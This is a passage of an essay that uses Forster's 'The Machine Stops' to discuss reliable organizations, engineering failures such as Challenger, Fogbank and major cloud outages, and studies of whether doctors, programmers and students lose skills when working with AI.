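Meanwhile, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including the political scientist Todd La Porte, whom Winner thanks in the preface to *Autonomous Technology*, studied hazardous systems that rarely failed. Air traffic control, an electricity grid and the US Navy's aircraft carriers all had far fewer serious accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest. Perrow summarizes the researchers' explanation as training, learning from experience and making safety a goal at every level. They also stressed redundancy, including overlapping duties that let people catch one another's mistakes. On a carrier, training never stops, because the crew is always changing. When the pace rises, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. This partly solves Perrow's dilemma, since the same organization can be centralized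 at one moment and decentralized at the next.

Landau and Chisholm (1995), in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, describe a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land bases until the crew found the tool, and the next day his superiors commended him at a ceremony. In the Machine, by contrast, Vashti could not even find out whether anyone else had complained.

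This research shows that people can run a system that none of them fully understands, provided that their knowledge overlaps and they keep using it. It doesn't show that any organization could do the same, because the researchers chose cases with good records and so could not tell how often organizations with similar habits fail. Before its faults began, the Machine would have had an excellent record too. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and, according to Perrow, found the optimistic one inadequate. Organizations protected their own interests, trained people badly and often failed to learn from mistakes. Sagan also argued that redundancy can do more harm than good.

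In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how careful people at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol came to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where two rubber O-rings should have formed a seal. Engineers had first found damage to a ring after a flight in 1981. The design allowed for no such damage, so they investigated, found what they took to be the cause and judged the risk acceptable. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the cold, but they could not prove their case to NASA's satisfaction, and their managers overruled them.

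Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. She had expected to find managers breaking rules to meet a schedule, but concluded that they had largely followed the rules. Each decision looked reasonable given the one before. Perrow judged the disaster more harshly, as a clearly avoidable result of large mistakes. The two views are partly compatible, since an avoidable mistake can still be hard to see for the people making it.

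Vashti's response to the fault in her symphony changes in a similar way: she is furious at first, but later accepts the sound as part of the melody. But NASA's engineers measured the damage, argued about it and wrote down their reasons, and they had the power to stop flying. Forster's people simply get used to things, and most of them could not repair anything if they tried. Their acceptance removes a warning, whereas NASA's led directly to the launch. The closest parallel is that both groups tolerated the danger because they trusted a safeguard. NASA's engineers accepted damage to the first ring partly because there was a second one behind it, and Forster's people put up with each new fault because they believe that the Mending Apparatus will deal with it.

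## Failed repairs and lost skills, 2000 to 2026

The American nuclear weapons programme provided an expensive test of Naur's claim that documents cannot replace the people who wrote them. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, set out to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The work required a classified material code-named Fogbank, which the Y-12 plant in Tennessee had made until 1989 and now had to make again.

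### Fogbank

*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the difficulties. The NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained of the original facilities. The NNSA knew this at the outset and counted Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant early enough to allow two years for relearning the process, to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute material.

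The new plant opened about a year late. The NNSA moved the pilot plant's money to other warheads in 2003 and restored only some of it, in 2004. It dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and felt sure it could do so again, although it warned in its own review of an earlier warhead programme against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO puts the cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the substitute, and $24 million to keep the waiting assembly plant in Texas ready. A figure of $92 million also circulates, but it counts the substitute twice.

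The Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the fault in a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, quoted in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the fault arose because their Fogbank was purer than the original. The old purification method had left behind an impurity that a later step depended on, and nobody had ever documented, tested or controlled it. Once the new team understood this, they worked out the right concentration, added the impurity deliberately and monitored it.

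The impurity means that Fogbank is not quite a textbook case of lost tacit knowledge. The original makers did not know that it mattered, so they could not have told their successors about it even if they had stayed. The NNSA denied having lost anything. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints a statement in which the agency insisted that it had never forgotten the recipe, and that retirements had merely complicated the job of building a new plant from scratch. This is hard to reconcile with GAO's account of the missing records, though the two agencies disagree more about what counts as knowing how to make something than about what happened. Engineers had enough of a recipe to follow, but it produced unusable Fogbank. GAO's evidence also points to poor management as much as to forgetting, since the delay in opening the plant matches the delay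 in the warhead almost exactly.

Production succeeded in the spring of 2008, and the NNSA delivered the last refurbished W76 in 2018. The new team came to understand the material better than the people who invented the process, which counts against Naur's strongest claim, that nobody can revive a dead program from its documents alone. But besides documents, the team had a pilot plant, help from national laboratories and private companies, and above all time, because the old warheads stayed in service while they worked. The people in Forster's story, by contrast, have to repair the Machine while they depend on it for air.

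### The outages of 2021 and 2025

Facebook's engineers had no such reserve of time on 4 October 2021. *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021), the company's account by Santosh Janardhan, describes how engineers ran a command during routine maintenance to check the capacity of the backbone, the network that links Facebook's data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres, and a bug kept an auditing program from blocking it. Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, then lost contact with the data centres. By design, they treated this as a sign that their own connection was faulty and withdrew from the internet, so nobody could reach them even though they were still running.

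The engineers also could not reach the data centres in the usual way. Both their normal remote access and the separate emergency network were down. The loss of the name servers had also disabled many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages, so the service and the tools for repairing it had a shared dependency. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where security measures meant to keep intruders out slowed them down. Even after the engineers had restored the backbone, they could not switch everything on at once, because power use had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden surge might have damaged equipment. They had practised restarting in what the company calls storm drills, but no drill had simulated the loss of the whole backbone. Service returned after about six hours.

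Physical access helped these engineers in the same way that the simple hinge on Vashti's door helps her, because it worked without the system that had failed. Unlike Vashti, the engineers knew what to do once they got inside.

The outage at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, began late on 19 October 2025 in its Northern Virginia region. It is closer to the failure of the Mending Apparatus, because the fault lay in software meant to keep the system in order. In its summary of the disruption, Amazon traces the outage to the automation that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other services rely. One component writes plans that list the servers that should receive traffic. Three copies of another component, called an Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the work continues if one copy fails.

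That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it was still working through an old plan, another applied a newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow Enactor had checked much earlier that its plan was current, so it then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up deleted this old plan even though it was now live, which left DynamoDB's address record empty. This also prevented every Enactor from applying further plans, so the automation could not repair the damage. Redundancy meant to protect the service had helped cause the failure, much as Sagan warned.

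Engineers identified the problem within an hour and restored the addresses by hand in a little over two and a half hours, repairing some of their internal tools along the way. Trouble then spread to the system that starts new virtual computers. It had lost track of the physical machines it manages and tried to re-register so many at once that requests expired before it could finish them and went back into the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Its engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted selected machines, and new virtual computers were starting normally again early the next afternoon, about fourteen hours after the first errors. Amazon then switched off the faulty address automation worldwide until it could be made safe. The queue was a small, real example of the runaway backlog that could have stopped the Machine, and engineers ended it by making some of the work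 wait, which the automation could not do.

### Doctors who have worked with AI

Both outages ended because somebody could still do by hand what the machines had stopped doing. The most prominent study of whether people keep that ability after working with AI for a while comes from Polish hospitals. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Newer equipment includes AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

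According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without AI (145 of 648). The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

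The comparison was not randomised, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the season or the mix of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI came in. The doctors may have found less because they were busier. Three months is also a short time for an experienced specialist to lose a skill, and the doctors may have lost a habit of attention rather than an ability. The study doesn't report whether their detection recovered.

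A Norwegian trial with a different design found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

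| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. This is reassuring but not decisive. For the experienced doctors, the statistical uncertainty allows a fall of roughly five points, not far from the Polish result. The measure also misses small adenomas, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. By then the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas AI had become routine at the Polish centres. If doctors pay less attention because they are used to having help nearby, the Polish design is more likely to show it.

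*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later did better without it than conventionally trained doctors, but the study was retrospective and compared only six people.

### Programmers who learn with AI

Unlike the Polish doctors, who had their skill before AI arrived, the successors to Forster's master brains apparently never acquired theirs, so people who are still learning are a closer comparison. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. One group could use a chat assistant, based on the 2024 model GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without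 AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz and was not significantly faster. *AI assistance coding skills*, a summary from Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, and the paper also reports a 17% difference. But 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%, which fits better with the summary's chart, where the group without AI averages about 65%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

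Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
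| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own way of working, so perhaps the stronger programmers asked better questions. Participants also took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they remembered a month later. In the pilot studies, about a quarter of the people assigned to work without AI on one recruitment platform used it anyway, despite explicit warnings.

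Later results are mixed. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents, which do far more of the work than chat assistants, raise productivity but harm understanding. Shen and Tamkin had expected agents to do more harm than chat assistants because people using agents spend less time working out what to ask. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the wider evidence. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, AI improved performance at first but lowered it once people had to work without it. Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with 211 participants, whose unaided test scores rose by 0.27 standard deviations after they had used an assistant. Most of that gain remained a week later, but people who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

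The trial that best separates the effects of AI from the effects of how people use it involved about a thousand high-school students. Bastani and colleagues gave some of them an ordinary GPT-4 tutor, which raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their later unaided exam scores by 17%. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of answers showed no detectable loss. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population, because the experiments are small and the large usage datasets do not record what people can do without AI.

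### Russell on enfeeblement

The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought Forster into this debate before most of the evidence existed. In the 2020 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he describes what he calls the enfeeblement problem. He estimates that people have put about "a trillion person years" into learning to be competent. The figure is plausible as an order of magnitude, since roughly a hundred billion people have ever lived and ten years of learning each would make a trillion. Russell argues that people did this because they had to. Grades, honours and Nobel prizes reward learning, but he thinks this culture exists mostly because competence has been useful. If machines do everything, that reason for learning disappears, and the culture may decay very rapidly unless people take steps to preserve it.

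Russell uses "The Machine Stops" to illustrate the result. In his account, everyone in the story is looked after, nobody has a useful job, and people spend their time on what he recognises as online courses. He exaggerates a little, since Forster's people do still tend the Machine. He ranks such a loss of purpose as a disaster alongside nuclear war and climate change. Like Winner, he doesn't mention in this passage that the Machine breaks down, and his argument doesn't depend on it, because he considers the harm complete while everything still works. Forster adds that the enfeebled people cannot rescue themselves when the Machine stops.

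Russell's remedy is to build machines that sometimes withhold help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. He reasons that people do not want to become dependent in the long run, so a machine that served their real preferences would leave them some things to do. The floor in Vashti's room, for example, would not lift a dropped Book back to her. But Vashti would certainly complain, and the machine would have to identify lasting interests that differ from everything she says and does. The remedy would also protect people's abilities only while the machine kept working.

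AI researchers have largely neglected deskilling. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on the subject, although the 2025 conferences alone published about 18,000 papers. A keyword search will miss some relevant work, but probably not much.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people. They may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The danger comes when these no longer provide a realistic way back, though the paper does not estimate how likely that is. A formal right is not enough if people cannot exercise it. Facebook's engineers were entitled to enter their own network throughout the outage, but for hours they had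 no means of doing so. Forster's people likewise control the Machine only in theory by the time its keepers admit that the Mending Apparatus needs mending.

### If the machines are good enough

One reply is that lost skill matters less as machines become more reliable. One expert who commented on the Polish study for the Science Media Centre (2025) put it as "who cares if more cancer is identified". Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose AI is unavailable for one colonoscopy in a hundred, and doctors without it find adenomas in six percentage points fewer patients than they used to. Averaged over all patients, the loss is 0.06 points, and a one-point rise in detection from AI would far outweigh it.

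The calculation depends on AI helping, and in the Norwegian trial it gave experienced doctors no measurable benefit. The same expert also noted the counterargument that unsupervised AI could repeat its own errors on a massive scale. The calculation also assumes that failures are scattered, so that a failure affecting one patient doesn't affect others and somebody can repair the system in the meantime. If people have lost the skill of repair itself, a rare failure can last indefinitely. Reliability makes this worse because, as Bainbridge warned, it leaves people out of practice.

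A stronger reply is that AI can also take over the understanding. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that it had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and few people have ever mastered it. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, completed the work in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. AI of this kind could read all of the master brains' directions together and trace a fault from one portion to another.

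That answers a large part of Forster's worry, though a proof is an easier case than the Machine. A proof doesn't wear out, and the program that checks it doesn't depend on the theorem being true, whereas an AI system that ran on the Machine's power would stop when the power did. A proof that has been checked may also be one that nobody understands. Theoretical computer scientists already treat this as a practical problem. The programme committee of STOC, one of their leading conferences, explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI, but every submission must now include a video of one of its authors explaining the work.
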